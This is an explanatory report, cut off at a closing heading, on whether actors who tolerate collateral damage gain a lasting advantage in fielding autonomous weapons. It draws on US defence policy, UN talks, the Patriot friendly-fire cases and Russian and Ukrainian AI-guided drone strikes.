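# Do actors who tolerate collateral damage gain a lasting edge in deploying autonomous AI?

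## What exactly is the claim?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a drone that finds its own targets and a program that spreads through a computer network and decides which machines to attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that autonomous weapons have already killed people, including three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

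To make an autonomous system safe for bystanders, its builder has to test it, limit where it may go and what it may attack, and often keep a person in the decision. An actor that does not care about bystanders can skip some of this work. A common worry is therefore that the less scrupulous side in a contest will field autonomous systems first and keep its lead. The worry extends beyond war, since companies that build AI models also compete and differ in how much they test before a release.

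### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. The US Department of Defense has used much the same definition since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by people's role in choosing targets, and that the sophistication of the technology matters little. A human-supervised weapon picks its own targets while an operator watches and can halt the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A drone with terminal guidance, software that steers it through the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen, is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it looks independent in its final seconds.

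Governments took much longer to agree on a common wording. They have discussed the matter since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty, but their expert group adopted a description by consensus only on 4 September 2026. It covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the operator. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates before the adoption that the description applies to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also said that people who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the target themselves. If they name only a class of targets and leave the machine to work out which objects belong to it, they have described the target but not chosen it, and the weapon still counts as autonomous.

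What counts as an autonomous weapon is still partly unsettled. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, describes networks in which a sensor spots a target, a separate program confirms it and a third component fires. Because the parts can swap roles as circumstances change, it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, would extend the American definition to any software that directs force, even if it runs only on a server. The Pentagon's directive exempts cyber capabilities altogether, which is one reason to keep the broader term "autonomous system" for programs that do damage without being weapons under its definition.

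No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed on 21 November 2026 to open negotiations on a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The expert group now has two more years to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Until then, the general law of war governs an army's use of autonomous weapons.

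### Control and collateral damage

Control is the ability to make a system hit only what its user intends, keep its effects within bounds, and stop it. A user may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a drone may strike accurately but be impossible to recall. An earlier draft from the expert group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (LAWS means lethal autonomous weapon systems), would have states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a system may make by itself. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning as it goes. There should also be a way to deactivate it in time, or a mechanism for it to destroy or disable itself. Under the American directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its set time and area must break off or get further input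 from its operator.

None of this requires a person to operate the weapon manually. The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control. People decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and may then let it run on its own. An autonomous weapon can therefore be under good control if its user has tested it thoroughly and confines it to a small area for a short time. Control can be poor even with a remote pilot, because a drone may drift off course once jamming cuts its radio link.

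Control fails for ordinary reasons as well as exotic ones. FAS's *weapons autonomy*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists on the original 2012 directive, repeats the Pentagon's list of causes, which includes human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding mistakes and enemy cyberattack. A builder who skips security work therefore exposes bystanders to accidents and also gives the enemy a way into the system.

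Collateral damage is unintended harm to people or property other than the target. Harm to civilians from a deliberate attack on them is not collateral damage, because they are the target. Under the law of war, the rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Neither this rule nor the rule of proportionality bans all collateral damage, but proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

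Distinction is hard for a machine partly because an object's status can change. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank does not pose that problem, which is why the ICRC wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. The ICRC also says that a weapon must not be used if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, and that they have to test it in realistic and varied conditions to know whether they can. An army that has skipped those tests has no good grounds for believing it can control its weapon, even if it can.

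A careful actor delays or restricts deployment until it expects collateral damage to stay under a limit it has set. That may be the legal limit or a stricter one, and it need not be zero. A reckless actor gives little or no weight to collateral damage when deciding whether to deploy. Both terms describe behaviour, so the same country can be careful with one system and reckless with another.

### What "reckless" covers

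In everyday use, "recklessness" lumps together at least three attitudes: indifference to harming outsiders, willingness to lose one's own forces or equipment, and willingness to lose control of the system altogether. *Humanity's Final Arms Race*, a 2021 opinion article in Common Dreams, treats concern for foreign civilians and concern for one's own soldiers as separate restraints on war. An actor can be indifferent to outsiders while being cautious in every other way.

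Tolerating collateral damage is different from tolerating losses among one's own forces or giving up control of a weapon. A general who sends autonomous drones against a town from several hundred kilometres away, so that none of his soldiers has to go near it, accepts civilian deaths but not deaths among his own troops. A commander who orders a strike on a crowded street to kill one officer has no regard for the passers-by, even if she keeps full control of the weapon by having a pilot steer every drone over a live video link. Someone who releases a self-spreading program with no means of recalling it gives up far more control than either, and may do so without any wish to hurt outsiders.

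Willingness to lose people also needs to be distinguished from willingness to lose machines, since an army values the two differently. Bondar and Mande describe how the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the two-person crew of an F-15E fighter shot down over Iran in April 2026. They conclude that robots should go to the front and people should move back. An army that follows this advice will readily accept losing drones because it wants to protect its crews.

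The claim is usually about indifference to outsiders, which limits how much time an actor can save. Such indifference lets an actor drop safeguards that protect only outsiders, such as software that recognises civilians or lists of protected buildings. It gives no reason to drop the work that tells friend from foe or keeps the enemy from taking over the drone. Many safeguards do both jobs. In a letter to the defense secretary, a US senator warns that a hurried revision of Directive 3000.09 could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego 2026). The letter includes no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. An actor that saves time by skipping tests that protect both outsiders and its own side risks blowback, which is harm from a weapon to its user or the user's allies, so it must be reckless about its own side too.

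### The claim in three steps

With these terms in place, the claim breaks into three parts:

1. Control takes time, and a reckless actor saves some of that time.
2. Fielding the system earlier brings a net benefit.
3. The benefit outlasts copying, countermeasures and punishment.

All of them have to hold. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others, but people who write on the subject often show that safeguards are slow and then assume the rest follows.

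**Time saved.** Governments believe that controls slow deployment. Senator Gallego's office quotes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that told the Pentagon to revise the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Such an order implies a delay, but it is not evidence of how long the delay is or how much of it a builder could avoid and still produce a working weapon. The relevant measure is the head start, the time between one side's first use of a capability and its rival's. This step of the argument would be weaker if careful actors fielded comparable systems just as early, or if both sides were waiting for the same chips and engineers and safeguards added nothing to the wait. It would also be weaker if reckless builders ran most of the same tests anyway because the weapon does not work without them.

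**Net benefit.** The case for fielding autonomous weapons early rests largely on speed and resistance to jamming. A remotely controlled weapon has to send information to its operator and wait for a command. The 2017 article *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* argues that doing without the communications link removes this delay and gives a clear tactical advantage over a slower, remotely controlled adversary. It also leaves the enemy no link to disrupt or hijack. But without the link, the user loses the most direct way to stop the weapon, though limiting the area and time in which it operates can partly make up for this.

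"Net" means that any extra hits must be weighed against the misses, the wasted munitions, the friendly casualties and the cost of repairing what the system broke. This step would be in doubt if early autonomous systems hit no more targets for the same money than piloted ones, or if units received them and then stopped using them. Lessons that builders learn from early failures count as a benefit, provided they lead to a better system later.

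**Durability.** A lasting edge is an advantage that remains after rivals have had time to copy, counter or punish it. Rivals can copy a capability very quickly if it is mostly software, and most quickly if it uses an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Countermeasures may be technical, such as a new kind of jammer, or as simple as a net over a road. Punishment includes retaliation, sanctions, and the loss of allies or customers. The step fails if rivals soon match or neutralise the capability, roughly restoring the previous balance, or if the penalties outweigh the gain.

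Whether an edge lasts depends on what the actor gains during its lead as well as how long the lead is. An actor that leads for only two months has a lasting edge if it uses that time to seize something its rival can never recover, while one that leads for two years in an indecisive war may end up with nothing. The cause of the lead also matters, because a country may stay ahead by having more factories and would have done so even with careful testing. The proper comparison is between what a reckless actor gained and what it would have gained by being careful. That comparison is rarely available from history, so most of the evidence will be indirect.

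### Three answers

One view is that the edge lasts, and Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, state it about as strongly as anyone. They describe Russia as "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has" in developing an autonomous drone, and as learning from every engagement. If combat experience improves the software, and better software brings more combat experience, then a small initial lead could grow, and a rival that deliberates will fall further behind. They write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and compare the prize to the first nuclear weapon, which in their view gave its owner the strategic advantage for a generation.

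Their argument is narrower than it may sound. They want the United States to experiment now, in its own training and exercises, without becoming reckless or giving up its principles. The software lead they ascribe to Ukraine and Russia comes mostly from building for front-line units and starting afresh, neither of which requires tolerating civilian deaths. The nuclear comparison is also open to dispute. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, so if the American advantage did last a generation, it was not because the United States was the only country with the weapon.

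Others expect the head start to fade. They can accept that safeguards take time and that early use helps, but still expect a rival under pressure to catch up, because it sees the weapon at work, recovers the wreckage, and has every reason to hurry. Their disagreement with the lasting-edge view is mostly about whether the leader learns faster than the follower copies. The weapons specialist McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, does not estimate how long a lead lasts, but she describes Russia and Ukraine both adding autonomous functions and racing towards full autonomy. She fears that battlefield incentives will push aside human decisions about proportional force, non-combatants and collateral damage. If the careful side catches up by dropping its own limits, the reckless side loses its lead, but civilians are worse off than before.

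The remaining answer is that tolerating collateral damage gives no edge to begin with. On this view, control is part of what makes a weapon useful, so recklessness mostly means delivering a worse weapon earlier. A commander wants the weapon to hit the intended target and leave friendly troops alone, and much of the engineering that achieves this also spares civilians. According to the Department of Defense's summary of its 2023 directive, weapons must be shown to work reliably and effectively under realistic conditions. A builder who skips that step doesn't learn whether the weapon works. The American government also argued in a 2018 paper that automated target recognition can both make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk of collateral damage.

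How far that is right seems to depend on the target. It is most persuasive when the target is small, mobile and close to the attacker's own troops, because a weapon that cannot discriminate is nearly worthless there. It is much less persuasive when the attacker wants to wear down a whole city or its power supply, because almost any hit serves that purpose.

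## How much time does control cost, and how much of it can be skipped?

Armed forces publish almost nothing about how long their controls take, so outsiders cannot say how many months the controls add to fielding an autonomous weapon. The steps in the American process are public, however, and few of them serve only to protect bystanders. An actor that skips only those few probably saves little time. It saves more by fielding a weapon that often picks the wrong target, but whether that is worthwhile depends on the weapon's price and how easily it recognises its targets.

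### From prototype to fielded weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised text of Directive 3000.09, sets out what has to happen before American troops may use an autonomous weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it doesn't cover laboratory work, pre-prototypes or field experiments, according to Breaking Defense. So the directive doesn't stop a careful builder from testing a prototype as early as a reckless builder would.

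Next, engineers test that the hardware and software do what the design requires, then try the whole weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who uses countermeasures. They look for unplanned, or emergent, behaviour and confirm that they can quickly reprogram the system if it misbehaves. After fielding, the armed service keeps collecting data, and software changes require new tests of the safety features. The Congressional Research Service notes that this applies even to changes that come from the machine's own learning.

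A new weapon also needs a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no procedure or deadline. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the directive still requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. The later review depends partly on test results, because the lawyers need to know what the weapon does.

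Senior officials then have to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, with the Pentagon's head of research the first time and its head of acquisition the second. Each time they check seven conditions, including the legal review and the state of the testing. One condition for fielding is that operators and commanders are adequately trained in what the weapon can and cannot do, and the service must certify that its operators have had this training.

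Many weapons need no senior approval. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, so a drone with terminal guidance can go into service through ordinary channels. It also exempts supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming equipment. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". The military could classify almost any weapon on a drone over enemy territory as self-defence.

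When a military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals and the conditions attached to them. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing or the armed services' duty to conduct legal reviews. A careful army at war can therefore skip much of the approval process and still test whether its weapon works.

### How long the steps take

The directive sets no time limit for any of this, and the Pentagon has released no figures for how long a review lasts. The closest thing to hard evidence is from 2019, when a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, so that review caused no documented delay in the directive's first seven years.

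The policy could still have affected development. Officials may have granted waivers, or developers may have left out autonomous functions to avoid triggering a review. Confusion could also have deterred some developers. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review for certain systems without explaining how to get one. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) was 15 pages long. The 2023 version has 24 pages, includes a flowchart and establishes a working group to advise on reviews. Several experts thought the longer text made approval easier.

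Since then the Pentagon has said less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who would not discuss reviews of specific weapons, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still "largely unforthcoming". Congress now requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, and a law for fiscal year 2026 also requires notice of every waiver. Those reports could eventually show how long reviews take, at least to the committees that receive them.

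The rules are changing. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be revised within 90 days, by early September, and reviewed every year. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. In mid-August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the 2023 version as the one in force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a related change, a Pentagon policy that requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

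The President's order still provides for testing. It calls for "rigorous" measures to make sure AI systems are reliable and secure, and gives officials 120 days to draft standard test methods. So a government that openly wants speed, and believes its rivals are less scrupulous, has not concluded that it should stop testing, though it may test less than before, as Gallego fears.

Some of the delay has little to do with control. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on an attempt to shorten the Pentagon's "historically lengthy approval processes" for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, list other obstacles, including export controls and the poor fit between military purchasing and the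 way technology companies work. A state that is indifferent to civilian harm still faces all of these obstacles.

### What a reckless actor can leave out

The table shows separately what each step does for outsiders and for the weapon's user. This division is approximate because the directive does not group its requirements this way.

| Step | What an actor indifferent to outsiders can drop | What it still needs |
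|---|---|---|
| Testing | Trials with civilians, civilian vehicles and protected buildings in view | Trials against jamming, decoys and hacking, and trials with friendly forces in view |
| Legal review | Nearly all of it | Enough to satisfy any allies or buyers who insist |
| Senior approval | Checks on legality and on risks to civilians | Checks on reliability, security, and limits of time and area |
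| Operator training | Rules for sparing civilians | How to start, stop and interpret the weapon |

Only the legal review comes close to benefiting outsiders alone. One of the seven conditions for formal development concerns "risks to non-targets", and non-targets include friendly troops. The directive also uses one term, "unintended engagement", for both force against anyone the commander did not mean to attack and unacceptable collateral damage. A test that counts unintended engagements therefore measures friendly fire and civilian harm together, so an actor that cares about only one of them still has to run most of the test.

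Even safeguards for foreign civilians can protect the state that adopts them. Gallego argues that if an American weapon kills people in a host country, that country may close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to provoke such a closure. Losing this access would seriously harm a state that fights from its allies' territory, but would matter much less to one that launches drones from its own.

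The time saved also depends on whether the tasks are done one after the other or at the same time. In a hypothetical case, a drone needs nine months of reliability testing and three months of legal review and civilian-recognition work. If the builder does these in sequence, a rival that skips the review and recognition work finishes in nine months instead of twelve. If two teams work in parallel, skipping that work saves the second team's wages but no time. In practice the tasks will overlap only partly, because the lawyers have to wait for at least some of the test results.

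Repeated reviews may matter more than the first delay. If an approved weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially, it needs a new senior review before development and another before fielding. In the Small Wars Journal article, Gerald Mako observes that military institutions expected to buy an asset and then maintain it, whereas new software can greatly expand what a drone does a week after delivery. If the enemy changes its jamming every month, a three-week review of each update would take up most of the update's useful life. A reckless actor would avoid that loss every time, but would still have to check that the new software hadn't broken anything it cared about.

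### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can detect, classify and engage incoming missiles automatically while a crew supervises. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between the two incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

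The British military's inquiry found that the battery had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that its crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and training had taught the battery's crew to react quickly and trust the machine. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, pointed out that Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very low rate of misidentification was dangerous.

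There is no sign that anyone neglected this work out of indifference, and the Patriot had been in service for years, but the case still shows what happens when identification and training fall short. None of the missing safeguards was meant to protect civilians, so an actor that cared only about its own side would have wanted all of them. The failures killed people, destroyed aircraft and gave the army's own pilots reason to fear its air-defence system. Such failures can also delay later deployment. Maas and colleagues note that conspicuous accidents with early systems may slow or stop it.

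The risk remains. Breaking Defense mentions the 2003 misfires when discussing an exemption that the Pentagon widened in 2023. A defensive system may now operate without its supervisor on site, and if the network fails, it may keep firing while nobody can see what it is doing.

The lesson applies less to a force with few friendly units in the area. A country with none of its own aircraft in the sky could switch on an air-defence system that is bad at telling aircraft apart and lose little.

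### A detector that is wrong three times in four

Like the Patriot, a hunting drone has to find a few targets among many harmless objects. The following example uses invented numbers.

A drone's camera scans 100 objects, of which 2 are valid targets. Its detector recognises 80% of valid targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. On average it makes 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 correct detections and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 wrong ones, or 6.5 in all. About three in four detections are wrong, even though the detector flags only 5% of non-targets, because there are so many more non-targets than targets.

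If a careful actor wants nine in ten attacks to be valid, a detector that still recognises 80% of targets can make only 1.6 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.18 wrong detections among the 98 non-targets. Its false-alarm rate has to fall from 5% to about 0.18%, roughly 28 times lower.

Proving that the rate is so low also takes longer. If testers show a detector *n* independent non-targets and it flags none of them, they can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take about 60 trials without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.18% would take about 1,650. The trials also have to cover the weather, light and camouflage that the drone will encounter, and testers may have to start again after a major software change.

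A reckless actor can deploy the first detector now. If every detection uses up one drone and every attack destroys what it hits, the reckless actor uses 6.5 ÷ 1.6, or about four drones, per valid hit. The careful actor will use 1.1. Real drones also miss or are lost to jamming, which raises both figures.

| Situation | Correct detections | Wrong detections | Valid share | Drones per valid hit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
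| First detector, 2 targets in 100 objects | 1.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 4.1 |
| Improved detector, 2 targets in 100 | 1.6 | 0.18 | 90% | 1.1 |
| First detector, 20 targets in 100 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 1.25 |
| Easily recognised targets (95% recognised, 0.5% false alarms), 2 in 100 | 1.9 | 0.49 | 80% | 1.26 |

Cheap drones make the waste tolerable. If each drone costs $500, a valid hit costs about $2,000 with the first detector and about $560 with the improved one, both far less than the $50,000 truck it destroys. With a $100,000 missile, a valid hit costs roughly $400,000 with the first detector and $110,000 with the improved one, so neither is worth using on trucks.

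Most of the waste disappears when targets are easy to recognise. Little else looks like a broadcasting radar or a warship on an empty sea, and where a column of tanks crosses open country, a large share of the objects are targets. In the last two rows of the table, even an unpolished detector is right four times in five, so both sides can field something useful early and the reckless actor gains less time. The reckless actor's advantage is greatest where targets are rare and hard to distinguish from other objects, but it also hits the most wrong objects there.

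Much also depends on whether drones or targets run out first. With plenty of drones, the first detector finds the same 1.6 targets as the improved one, and the reckless actor loses only some cheap drones. If each side has only 1,000 drones a month, the reckless actor makes about 246 valid hits a month and the careful one 900. A careful side that started a year late would then overtake its rival's total hits in four and a half months, assuming the rival had not improved its detector in the meantime.

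Wrong detections can also include the attacker's own vehicles. If 10 of the 98 non-targets are the attacker's, the first detector flags one of them on every second pass, so the attacker would destroy roughly one of its own vehicles for every three enemy ones. Few commanders would accept that near their own lines, but they might accept the same error rate 50 kilometres behind the enemy's, where none of the vehicles are theirs.

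A careful actor doesn't have to wait for the improved detector either. It can field the first one as early as a reckless actor does and have a person check the 6.5 flagged objects before the drone attacks. If that person makes no mistakes, every attack is on a valid target. The human check makes the drone semi-autonomous, so it no longer needs senior approval under the American directive. But the drone then needs a working radio link and someone to watch the screen, which limits its use under heavy jamming or in very large numbers. Recklessness therefore gives a head start mainly in attacks that a person cannot supervise. This is narrower than a head start in AI-guided drones generally, but jamming may make it the advantage that matters most.

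### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

In its 2018 paper, the American government argued that autonomy can spare civilians in other ways besides improving accuracy. Better sensors could alert commanders to civilians they had missed, and a munition could disable itself if it failed to find its target. A robot also has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. If this is right, a country that delays autonomous weapons to protect civilians may be exposing them to worse weapons in the meantime.

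Whether the American argument is right depends heavily on how accurate the machine is. Suppose a human operator attacks the wrong target once in every five attacks (another invented figure), or 0.25 times for every valid attack. The improved detector makes about 0.11 wrong attacks for every valid one, less than half the operator's rate, while the first detector makes about 3, twelve times the operator's rate. The argument could therefore hold for a well-tested weapon and fail badly for a hasty version of the same weapon, so it doesn't justify fielding the hasty version, as a reckless actor would.

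The Red Cross replies that accuracy is only part of what the law demands. Recognising a bus, to use its example, does not settle whether it is a lawful target, because that can depend on whether it is carrying troops. The expected civilian harm and military advantage can also change between launch and impact. The Red Cross holds that people must carry out these legal duties, which is hard when the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. In 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and on any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on targets, area, duration and scale.

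The Americans and the Red Cross disagree less about attacking a warship or a radar far from civilians than about attacks in towns. The Red Cross would allow some autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature, which are also the targets that machines recognise best. In towns, the Americans assume that better recognition will outweigh the loss of human judgment at the last moment, while the Red Cross doubts that recognition can replace that judgment. Many of the benefits that the Americans list do not require autonomy, because a weapon can have better sensors and a self-disabling fuse and still wait for a person's approval.

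Combat evidence could help settle the matter, but there is very little of it and more may be hard to gather. As Mako notes, a drone that works without a data link may leave no video and no operator's log, so investigators cannot easily establish what it attacked or why. The lack of records also hurts the force using the drones, because a reckless actor that does not record its drones' mistakes will find it harder to correct them. Even Bondar and Mande at CSIS, who want the United States to move faster, ask for systematic analysis after each mission so that the force knows where its systems fail.

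## Did tolerance of civilian deaths put Russia's autonomous drones in the field first?

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later Kramer reported in The New York Times that the drone had no human pilot and was guided by an experimental AI system (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026).

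The strike is only weak evidence for the worry that an actor indifferent to bystanders will deploy autonomous weapons first. Ukraine was testing such weapons too, perhaps earlier, and Russia had other reasons to move quickly.

### What investigators found in Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft made largely of foam and plywood. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined its wreckage and that of other Molniyas that had struck the city. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) lists their reasons for thinking that nobody was flying them. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting a radio signal. Inside the drones, investigators found the Nvidia Jetson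 Orin, a commercial minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software in flight. Its unencrypted data included pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object the software could recognise and attack.

The missing antenna rules out a remote pilot, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The minicomputer could have been there only for navigation. Only the target-recognition code suggests that the drone picked its own target, and the published descriptions of that code come from Ukrainian officials.

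Investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, search for an object it had learned to recognise, most likely a propane tank, and steer into it. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". On 6 July it never reached a tank because, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building near the station. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved the three victims, because the drone failed at flying.

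Officials showed reporters debris from two other drones that had not detonated, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module inside was a Jetson Orin. But as Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that Russia was flying drones with these computers at Zaporizhzhia, but they have to rely on the investigators for the claim that the drone that killed the three people was one of them.

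Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon is also debatable. The United Nations chair distinguishes between choosing a target and describing one. By that distinction, the operator arguably chose the target by picking the petrol station, and the software only decided where to hit it. The experts who spoke to the Times regarded the tank as the target, which would make the drone autonomous. Their view seems better, since a drone that had drifted to a different petrol station would presumably have attacked a tank there, and no operator could have stopped it.

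Finally, the strike may have involved more than tolerance of collateral damage. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its trial drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. The software was not targeting the three people who died, so their deaths were collateral damage in the sense used here. But a petrol station that serves civilians is not a lawful target. If the officials are right, Russia was deliberately attacking civilian sites, which is worse than accepting collateral damage.

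### The V2U

Russia had probably used a drone of this kind elsewhere before Zaporizhzhia. Bondar (2026) concluded in April that Russia had "likely" already fielded a fully autonomous drone and was still developing it despite civilian casualties (*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, CSIS). This drone, the V2U, carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres. Its Jetson Orin computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection program, to find vehicles, infrastructure and people.

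The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile-phone network, so an operator could at least sometimes have been in contact with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could steer them or call them back after launch.

Bondar also describes seven V2Us that reportedly left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar interprets this as the group choosing its own target, but it happened months before the first V2Us without modems turned up. If these seven had modems, as V2Us recovered a few weeks later did, a person could have sent them there.

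The extent of the earlier civilian harm is also unclear. The study gives no casualty figures, and in August Bondar told the Times that the Zaporizhzhia deaths would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The earlier casualties may have been injuries, or deaths that nobody could firmly attribute to an autonomous drone.

Even so, the finding that Russia continued regardless suggests that harm to civilians did not halt the programme. It does not show how much longer the programme would have taken if Russia had tried to avoid that harm.

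### Ukraine's tests

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026, Semafor) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first "Russian-inflicted" ones without a human in the loop. Ukraine may have killed people this way two years earlier.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that in mid-2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. He said the drones then cut their communications and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they looked for targets within a set area and attacked whatever they found. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying. Ukraine later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

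This evidence is thin. No one has reported watching the attacks as they happened, so the soldiers' deaths are inferred from what the piloted drones showed afterwards. Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living and was speaking at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and Kyiv has not confirmed his account. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Ars Technica, adds that it is unclear how well the drones chose and hit targets compared with human pilots.

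The evidence for later tests in Crimea is better. In an interview on 30 July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had used a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot, in trial strikes on the Russian-occupied peninsula (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Ukraine had not mass-produced it. Fedorov was in a position to know, though he named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. As of late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Crimean strikes.

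Ukraine's official position is more restrictive. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine denies fielding weapons that can select and attack targets without people, and it supports United Nations resolutions that stress the human role in using force. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA says his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. These statements are compatible with the Crimean tests only if a trial strike does not count as fielding. Small Wars Journal also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with Meduza's report that terminal guidance is already used on a large scale.

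Ukraine's leadership has not been reluctant about the technology either. While still minister, Fedorov called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons", according to razomua.media. In Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*, he sets the goal of equipping "100%" of front-line drones with machine vision and AI. That goal includes terminal guidance, so it does not commit Ukraine to removing people from every decision.

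### Who was first?

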